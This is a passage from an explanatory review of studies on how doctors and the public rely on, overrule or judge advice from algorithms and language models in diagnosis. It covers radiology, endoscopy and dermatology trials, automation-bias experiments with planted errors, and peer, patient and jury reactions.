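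Other experiments have found a preference for algorithms. In one by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and then guessed again. He actually weighed 164 pounds. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

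On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people predicted the popularity of songs and how attractive one person would find another. When they asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected the opposite.

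The two sets of findings are compatible, because the people Logg and colleagues studied had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model make mistakes were also more willing to rely on it.

The preference for algorithms also depends on the alternative. In another experiment, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Expertise matters too. The 70 national security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. This made them less accurate than ordinary people who received the same algorithmic advice. If the professionals had been offered only algorithmic advice, they might have appeared to dislike algorithms, when in fact they disregarded advice in general.

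Even people who prefer an algorithm may use it too little. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that had drawn on 314 people's estimates, and told others that it came from one randomly chosen person. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's, but they gave it a weight of only 34%, although by the researchers' standard they should have adopted its answer completely.

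### How the public sees medical advice from AI

People may react differently when the advice concerns health. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 members of the public written answers to patients' questions about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. A language model had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited them. The researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI.

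When the label mentioned AI, people rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic, but just as easy to understand. In the second of the two experiments, they also said they were less willing to follow the advice. Labelling the answers as the work of both AI and a doctor did not help, even though that label was accurate.

These effects were small. In the first experiment, people rated answers labelled "doctor" 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than answers labelled "AI". If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the "doctor" label would give a higher rating than one who saw the "AI" label about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The second experiment also offered people a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who saw the "doctor" label, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who saw the "AI"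 label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The participants judged advice to imaginary patients, so the study can't show what they would do if they were ill. But it suggests that people can rate AI slightly lower and still be just as interested in trying it.

### Radiologists who used AI badly without rejecting it

Doctors can accept that an AI is good and still not benefit from it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities.

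The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. History can help a radiologist interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy area might be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. The radiologists gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

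Some radiologists assessed different patients in each of the four conditions. Others assessed the same patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers. A third group assessed each patient without the AI and then with it. To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

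The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' own estimates with the AI's reached 0.88, so their estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists gave the AI some weight. When they could see its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. In a final survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference, so carelessness is not a good explanation either.

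On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when its own prediction was uncertain. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced that of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was wrong. A perfectly rational reader with correct beliefs about the AI would not lose accuracy on average from seeing its output, because they could always disregard it. The radiologists must therefore have made mistakes when combining the AI's information with their own.

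### Combining two pieces of evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistakes with a version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's result)

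The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives this result for patients with the disease than for patients without it. The weights *d* and *b* show how much the doctor relies on each source, and both should equal 1.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia. The AI then flags the X-ray, and such flags are six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. (These numbers are invented.) The doctor's own odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the two sources are independent, the doctor should multiply the odds by 6:

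Full weight: 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%

A doctor who gives the AI half weight on the logarithmic scale multiplies by the square root of 6 instead:

Half weight: 0.25 × √6 ≈ 0.61, a probability of 38%

Agarwal and colleagues call this first error automation neglect, in which doctors give the AI's information less weight than their own. On its own, this error would make the AI less helpful but not harmful. Doctors would still revise their assessments in the right direction, but not far enough, so any decision that changed would change for the better.

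The second error is to treat the AI's result as independent when the doctor and the AI have looked at the same image. Suppose the doctor arrived at 20% because of a faint shadow on the X-ray, and the AI is reacting to the same shadow. Across all patients, the AI flags 60% of those with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, which gives the ratio of 6. But among patients whose X-rays show such a shadow, it flags 90% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those without it, so for this patient a flag is only 1.5 times as likely with pneumonia as without it.

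| How the doctor uses the flag | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% |
| Counts only what it adds to the doctor's own reading | 27% |
| Treats it as independent, with half weight | 38% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 60% |

If the doctor orders more tests whenever the probability is above 30%, ignoring the AI would lead to the right decision, but giving it half weight would lead to the wrong one because the doctor would be counting the shadow twice.

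An answer of 38% is therefore too low if the AI's evidence is independent and too high if it mostly repeats what the doctor has already seen. We cannot tell which mistake occurred from how far the doctor moved towards the AI alone. Encouraging doctors to trust the AI more would reduce the first error but worsen the second.

Even a careful doctor would find it hard to adjust correctly, because they would need to know how often the AI flags similar-looking X-rays from patients without the disease, and doctors rarely learn this in ordinary practice. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model with both errors best described the radiologists' answers, but they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had mistaken beliefs about the AI. For example, the radiologists may have believed that the AI examines images very differently than they do, which was the suggested reason AI agreement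 reassured radiologists in the 2023 experiment.

The researchers conclude that, unless these errors can be corrected, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The choice would depend on the prediction and the cost of the radiologist's time. This follows from their data, but they tested one algorithm, first described in 2019, and their main results concern two broad types of abnormality. Radiologists in the MASAI mammography trial did well with AI support, although part of the benefit may have come from how the AI divided up the work.

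### Correct warnings that endoscopists disregarded

A study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which changes to the lining of the gullet can lead to cancer, seems at first to show much stronger resistance to AI. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 doctors judged 96 videos of the gullet with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. In nearly 16% of decisions, the doctor gave the wrong answer even though the AI was right.

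That figure is a share of all 1,034 decisions, including the many in which the doctor needed no help. The study's counts show what happened in each situation:

| Without AI, the doctor was | The AI was | Decisions | Doctor correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 (98%) |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 (36%) |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 (71%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 (6%) |

Doctors stuck with a wrong answer in 154 of the 240 decisions (64%) where only the AI was right, and switched to a wrong answer in 20 of the 70 (29%) where only the doctor was right. Under-reliance was therefore the bigger problem. The AI raised the doctors' accuracy from 69% to 74%, which was still below the AI's own 85%.

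Roser and colleagues attribute the disregarded advice to algorithm aversion, but their study cannot establish this because no doctor received the same advice from a human. People also often give too little weight to human advice. According to Logg and colleagues, they typically move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate. The doctors switched in 36% of decisions, which does not look unusually low by comparison, although changing a diagnosis is not the same as adjusting a number.

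The AI's display may also have mattered. The highlighted area had stayed on the screen steadily in 82% of the cases where doctors corrected a mistake, but in only 37.5% of those where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. A flickering highlight might reasonably make a doctor doubt even a correct warning. Some doctors said in interviews that the AI's suggestion "did not feel right" but could not explain why. In a survey, they generally rated its predictions as trustworthy.

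In 11 decisions, doctors who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer with it, even though the AI was right. Roser and colleagues count these as algorithm aversion, but the doctors may have judged the same video differently on a second viewing. Five of the 11 came from the study's four experts, too few people to show that expertise makes doctors resist AI.

### How much the label explains

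In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to look for broken bones in X-rays and to agree or disagree with advice labelled as human or AI. Their experiments allow a direct comparison between the effect of the label and the general influence of advice. The human advice supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from trained radiologists in the second. Each analysis included 46 people.

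Participants took longer to respond to AI advice than to radiologists' advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the first experiment, the label had no clear effect on how often they agreed with the advice. In the second, they agreed slightly less often with the AI than with the radiologists when the advice correctly said that a bone was not broken (88% compared with 92%).

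The researchers fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. The results suggested that people wanted a little more evidence before responding to AI advice, though this was less certain in the second experiment. The results also showed that people tended to agree with advice from either source, and this tendency was 5 to 30 times as large as the effect of the AI label.

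Doctors may differ from the public, but the first experiment by Gaube and colleagues had a similar result. Wrong advice lowered radiologists' accuracy by about 40 percentage points, while labelling the advice as AI had no detectable effect on accuracy. The label seems to explain some of what specialists say about AI, especially if they have seen it make mistakes, but there is little evidence that it explains much of what they do with a diagnosis once they have read it. Doctors who have nothing against AI can still rely on it too little because they weigh evidence poorly, are attached to their own first opinion or are generally reluctant to take advice.

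The label could matter more before doctors see the advice. These experiments showed the advice to every participant, but doctors at work often have to decide whether to open the program at all, and may worry about how colleagues would judge them for using it. Researchers could test this by letting doctors choose between a colleague's opinion and an equally accurate AI's before seeing either.

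## Doctors diagnosing with a language model

The doctors in the source-label experiments read a finished diagnosis, but a doctor who consults a chatbot such as ChatGPT has to describe the case, decide what to ask, and judge an answer that comes with a fluent explanation. Trials have found doctors relying on language models too little and too much, and one study found both problems among the same doctors.

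### GPT-4 and the doctors who used it

The best-known trial is now mostly of historical interest, because it used GPT-4 in late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors, about half of them still in training, to use either GPT-4 and their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, or the usual sources alone. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

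For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave the six cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each, and its median score was 92%.

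After adjustment, GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but this comes from only 18 answers, and the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30. The scoring rewarded thoroughness. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, so a doctor who named the right disease but gave few reasons would score below a model that wrote out everything. Clinicians had also chosen and summarised the facts in each case beforehand, which a doctor with a real patient has to do first.

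### Poor questions or ignored answers

Even so, doctors who could consult GPT-4 should have done better than they did. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may not have known how to get good answers from it, since a model's output depends on how the user words the request and they had no training in this. They also suggest that the doctors may have stuck to their first ideas and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not test either explanation.

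All 22 doctors whose chat records survived had used GPT-4, whereas many doctors had not opened the chest pain rules. Those who already used chatbots more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4, while the others scored half a point lower. This fits the idea that skill matters, but the 5-point gain is uncertain, with a range from −7 to 16.

Training should help if poor questions were the main problem. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training, including how to recognise the model's mistakes. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 of these doctors completed a trial much like the American one. The mean score was 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

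This is a very large benefit, but the trial cannot show how much of it came from the training, because both groups had been trained. The doctors without GPT-4o also scored far lower than their American counterparts, so the model had more room to improve their scores. GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But LUMS reports that the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, which according to Qazi involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed. Always deferring to the model would have raised the doctors' average score but made them do worse in those cases.

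### Changing the workflow

Another approach is to make skilled prompting unnecessary. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors the same six cases that Goh and colleagues had used, with a version of GPT-4 that already had detailed instructions, so doctors only had to paste in the case. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then pasted in the case and their answers. The program could then summarize where the doctor's answers matched or differed from the model's, and critique each diagnosis.

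Doctors averaged 85% when the model answered first. Those who answered before the model averaged 75% initially and 82% with its help. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than the assisted doctors.

No group worked without AI throughout, so some of the second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. That cannot explain the first group's result, since those doctors answered only once and still beat the baseline by 9.9 points. However, the doctors in both groups had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial, so the new workflow may not explain all of the gains. In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

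The order of work also influenced the model. In a sample of 29 cases where it saw the doctor's answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, even though its instructions were to disregard them. In 29 matched cases where it didn't see the doctor's answers, the figure was 3%. A doctor who types in a suspicion and feels reassured when the model agrees may therefore just be seeing that suspicion repeated.

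The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found that a list of possible diagnoses raised doctors' accuracy by only 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0), and a model's standard answer raised it by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8).

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask, so the doctors didn't have to type. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference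 of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The doctors without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up, so the benefit over normal practice is probably smaller. The researchers defined a hard case as one that these doctors got wrong, which probably exaggerates how much the assistant's effect depended on difficulty. It seemed to help by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and to do harm by 8 points on the easiest. Some of the doctors who got the hard cases wrong will have been unlucky, which makes the assistant look better on those cases, and where the doctors without it got everything right, it could only look worse.

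### Both errors in the same doctors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded doctors' answers before they saw any advice, so the study could count both errors, trusting the advice too much and trusting it too little. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA. This system searches guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model to answer from the passages it finds. The doctors judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

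Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's figures imply the following breakdown:

| Alone, the doctor was | CORA was | Decisions | Doctor correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 (99%) |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The doctors under-relied on CORA in 61 decisions and over-relied on it in 17. They followed good advice and resisted bad advice at almost the same rate, but when only the doctor or CORA was right, it was far more often CORA, so the doctors had more chances to under-rely on it. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right 87.5% of the time. Choosing perfectly between their own answer and CORA's would have raised that to 94%.

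Poor prompting cannot explain the 61 missed corrections, because the correct answer was on the screen, with sources, and the doctors did not have to ask for anything.

What the doctors thought of those sources made a big difference:

| | A passage seemed to support CORA's answer | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
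| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage about the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look well founded even though the passage doesn't prove it. The second row supports this, but it contains only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't randomize citation quality, so doctors who already doubted their own answers may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to switch.

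The right-hand column shows a less obvious problem. Among the 75 decisions where no passage seemed to support CORA and only the doctor or CORA was right, CORA was right in 50. Doctors treated weak citations as a reason to keep their own answer, which in these cases was usually a mistake. The citations were some guide to whether CORA was right, but not a good enough one to justify rejecting it so often.

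People may also be poor judges of whether a model has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom exercise in which 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a high rating did not indicate whether the chatbot had improved a student's accuracy.

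### Planted errors

Qazi's team then tested how trained doctors respond when the model is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

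| | Errors in three cases | No planted errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 73.3% | 84.9% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 76.1% | 90.5% | 18.3 points |

The two rows are largely the same finding, because the scoring rule that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered gave up to 18 points for the top diagnosis and only one for a correct next step. The scores also cannot be compared directly with those of Goh and colleagues, who gave the final diagnosis much less weight.

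The effect of a single flawed recommendation must have been larger than the gap between the two groups' averages. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. If the 30% of doctors who did not consult GPT-4o were unaffected, the gap on those cases among doctors who did consult it would be about 40 points.

The model's errors therefore misled these doctors even though they had training and could choose whether to consult it. The trial does not show how much better they would have done with less training, or whether they would have been better off without the model.

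That last question is open because every doctor had access to GPT-4o. The comparison group received good advice, so the 28 points combine the help that the other group missed with any harm the errors did. If doctors working alone would have scored 70% on the three cases, good advice might have raised this to 85% and bad advice lowered it to 57%. The harm would then be 13 points. If they would have scored 57% alone, the bad advice did no harm at all, and the entire gap was missed help. (These numbers are invented, except for the gap.)

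In the team's earlier trial, trained doctors without a model scored 42.6%, compared with 73.3% for the doctors who received errors in half of their cases. The cases and scoring may have differed, so the comparison is weak, but it would be rash to conclude that the flawed model was worse than no model.

Other studies do show that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. The doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 17 decisions. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy lower than it was without AI.

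### Would a colleague's errors have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the planted-error trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not a special weakness for advice from a machine. Doctors might have made the same mistakes if the errors had come from a respected colleague or a textbook. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the errors from a human source.

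The best available evidence favours the objection. When Gaube and colleagues gave doctors wrong diagnoses for chest X-rays, accuracy fell about as much when the advice was labelled as a radiologist's as when it was labelled as an AI's. But that experiment used short findings prepared by experts, and a chatbot's long, confident explanation might be more persuasive than a colleague's brief note. Researchers could test this by repeating Qazi's trial with a third group that receives the flawed text, word for word, as a senior doctor's opinion, and a fourth that receives no advice.

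The Spanish trial helps estimate how often doctors would have made the model's mistake anyway. The assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the doctor could see it, and in 38.8% if it was hidden. Many matches that look like over-reliance were therefore probably errors the doctor and the model made independently, perhaps because the patient's symptoms were misleading. The 17-point difference is consistent with some over-reliance, but its confidence interval (−2.7 to 36.8) includes zero.

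That problem affects Qazi's trial less, because it also measured how often the other group of doctors erred on the same cases when the advice was sound. Zwaan and colleagues' objection still applies, because a lower score alone does not establish automation bias. Some doctors may have checked the recommendation carefully and found it convincing.

The choice of remedy depends on whether the doctor would have believed a colleague too, though this makes no difference to the patient. If doctors defer to machines in particular, reminding them that AI makes mistakes might help. If they accept any plausible, well-written account of a case, they need a way to check the content. Qazi's team has since tested a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

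### Who uses these models, and who tests them

The participants in these trials give a rough idea of how quickly use has grown. In late 2023, 16% of the doctors recruited by Goh and colleagues used a language model at least weekly, and 16% had never tried one. About a year later, 39% of those recruited by Everett and colleagues used generative AI at least weekly, and 9% had never used it. The share using AI weekly among all doctors at the time was probably lower, because these doctors had all volunteered for a study of AI and most worked at academic hospitals. They may also have used it more for letters and emails than for diagnosis. The figures are now almost two years old.

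The products vary. Goh and colleagues noted in 2024 that many American health systems already offered staff a chatbot that met privacy rules, often with little or no training. The assistant in the Spanish trial is a commercial product that Medsys AI made for consultations. A clinic may also not be using the best model available. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama 4 Scout for CORA because a hospital can run it on its own computers, which keeps patients' data in the building and prevents the model from changing without notice.

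Tests of such products are often neither independent nor realistic. The Spanish trial has three authors, one of whom works for Medsys AI, although the graders did not know which consultations had used the assistant, and the team has published its data and code. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares Doctorina, a clinical AI system, with eight doctors and four general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. None of the doctors used Doctorina, so the study did not test how doctors respond to its advice. The paper calls for a test in routine care that measures outcomes relevant to patients.

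Most research on language models in healthcare has the same gap. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies, over 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

### When the model is better than the doctor

The leading models now do much better on written cases than doctors working alone. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3, since replaced by stronger models, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists working on 302 of those cases did so 15.9% of the time. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, though those doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, GPT-5 without any sources correctly answered 92.7% of a pool of questions, while doctors working alone correctly answered 70.8% of the questions they were given from that pool.

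In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a model also matched or beat doctors when given real, unedited emergency department records, according to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*. The model still did not have to examine anyone or notice that a patient was frightened to go home.

The more accurate a model is, the more correct diagnoses a doctor misses by ignoring its advice, and the harder it is to overrule that advice successfully. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the algorithm diagnosed 80 correctly. Only the doctor was right in 10 cases, and only the algorithm was right in 20. Suppose a better model diagnoses 95 correctly, with only the doctor right in 3 cases and only the model right in 28.

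Suppose also that the doctor is fairly good at sensing when the model's advice is wrong. The doctor overrules it in 80% of the cases where only the doctor is right, but also in 20% of the cases where only the model is right.

| How the doctor uses the advice | Correct with the 80% model | Correct with the 95% model |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 70 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 80 | 95 |
| Overrules it when suspicious | 84 | 92 |
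| Follows it exactly when it is right | 90 | 98 |

By acting on suspicion, the doctor corrects 8 of the weaker model's wrong diagnoses and overturns 4 of its correct ones. With the better model, the doctor corrects 2 or 3 and overturns 5 or 6. The doctor is just as good at spotting errors, but the better model makes so few that most of the doctor's suspicions are false alarms, like most alerts from a sepsis model with a low PPV. To do better than accepting the model's advice every time, the doctor needs stronger evidence before overruling it, such as a test result that the model did not have.

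The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. One doctor in the trial by Everett and colleagues noticed that the model had listed a fever for a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold. Anyone who rereads the case can catch that kind of mistake, but a wrong diagnosis that fits most of the findings and cites a relevant guideline is much harder to spot. As in mammography, a long run of correct answers also makes doctors less likely to check.

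Over-reliance is also hard for researchers to measure when a model is rarely wrong. Chanda and colleagues recorded 736 decisions, but the doctor was right and CORA wrong in only 48 of them. If CORA had erred in 2% of decisions and doctors had been right in half of those, there would have been about seven, far too few to measure over-reliance. A study could plant errors, as Qazi's team did, but doctors who see a mistake in every second case may soon become more suspicious than they would be at work. Without planted errors, a study would need many thousands of decisions and a reliable record of what each doctor thought before seeing the advice.

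## How colleagues, patients and juries judge doctors who use or overrule AI

Doctors in experiments on AI advice usually lose nothing by giving a wrong answer. At work, patients and colleagues judge a doctor who consults a computer, and if a patient is harmed, a jury may have to decide whether the doctor was negligent. A doctor who expects blame may avoid using an accurate algorithm, or follow advice they are fairly sure is wrong.

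### Patients' views of doctors who consult a computer

*Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments in which people read about a consultation and rated the doctor. In the first two, students imagined that they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in a deep vein. The doctor made the diagnosis unaided, with a computer program, or with one from a prestigious medical centre. The third experiment repeated the ankle version with 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. In all three, people rated the unaided doctor highest on diagnostic ability.

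The fourth experiment tested 131 medical students. In some students' version of the story, the doctor followed the program's recommendation. In others, the doctor overruled it by treating the patient either more or less aggressively than it advised. The students still gave their highest ratings to the doctor who had used no program, so overruling the program did not make up for having consulted it.

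People seem to think less of doctors for getting help from a machine, rather than for getting help at all. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) found that participants rated an unaided doctor above one who used a computer, but not above one who asked an expert colleague. The effect of using a computer was larger among people who believe that their health depends mainly on what they do themselves, while attitudes to statistics made no difference.

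In an experiment with 59 undergraduates, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, found that people rated a doctor who used an aid lower than one who didn't when the diagnosis was correct, and higher when it was wrong. The students apparently gave the aid some of the credit and blame. Since most diagnoses are correct, a doctor who uses an aid would lose a little credit more often than they would escape some blame.

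Not consulting a diagnostic aid seems to be safer for a doctor's reputation. Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, found that people did not rate a doctor as significantly less competent for failing to consult an available aid.

### Colleagues' views

Doctors also depend on their reputation among other doctors, who refer patients to them. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, to read about a doctor who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the doctor used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, or used it to check a decision already made.

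| Average rating | No AI | AI to check | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's overall experience of care (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

These effects are large. Clinicians rated the doctor who used AI as the main tool about 1.4 standard deviations lower for clinical skill than the doctor who used no AI. Using AI only to check a decision reduced the gap to about 0.6 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.4 means that a clinician who read about the doctor without AI would give a higher rating than one who read about the doctor relying on AI about 84% of the time. When members of the public rated the reliability of medical answers labelled "doctor" or "AI", the equivalent figure was only 58%.

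The same clinicians thought less of a colleague who used AI, but they still saw some value in it. They rated its usefulness for making accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7 on average, and gave 4.96 to a version customised for their institution.

Some of the penalty may be fair, because a doctor who relies on a program to choose a routine diabetes drug may well know less about diabetes than one who doesn't need to. The experiment had no version in which the doctor looked the answer up in a reference work or asked a colleague, so it can't show how much of the penalty is specific to AI. The participants were volunteers, about 7% of the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list, who answered in August and September 2024. Using AI has become more common since then and may now look less like an admission of weakness. But patients already rated doctors lower in 2007 for using much simpler programs,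 so the attitude may be slow to change.

A doctor who wants to protect their reputation would decide first and consult the AI afterwards, if at all. This order may also guard against anchoring, but it is not necessarily more accurate. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did at least as well when they saw the model's analysis first.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

In court, overruling an AI can hurt a doctor more than having used one. The psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study in which 1,334 American adults acted as jurors (2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes the participants). The jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers varied whether the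 radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its error rate | About 33% |
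| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and the patient suffered the same harm. In the lung cancer case, where the patient died, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

For the brain bleed, an AI that disagreed cost the radiologist about 17 percentage points, while an AI that agreed helped by only about 6. This makes it possible to estimate when having an AI would make the average missed bleed harder to defend. If the AI had flagged a share *q* of the bleeds that the radiologist missed, the average share of jurors against the radiologist would be:

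73% × *q* + 50% × (1 − *q*)

This exceeds 56% once *q* is above roughly a quarter. The radiologist might still face fewer lawsuits overall, because a good AI would also prevent some missed bleeds.

The jurors had some reason to judge as they did. If the AI found the bleed, it was probably visible, and the radiologist had a reason to look again. When the AI missed it too, that was some evidence that the bleed was hard to see.

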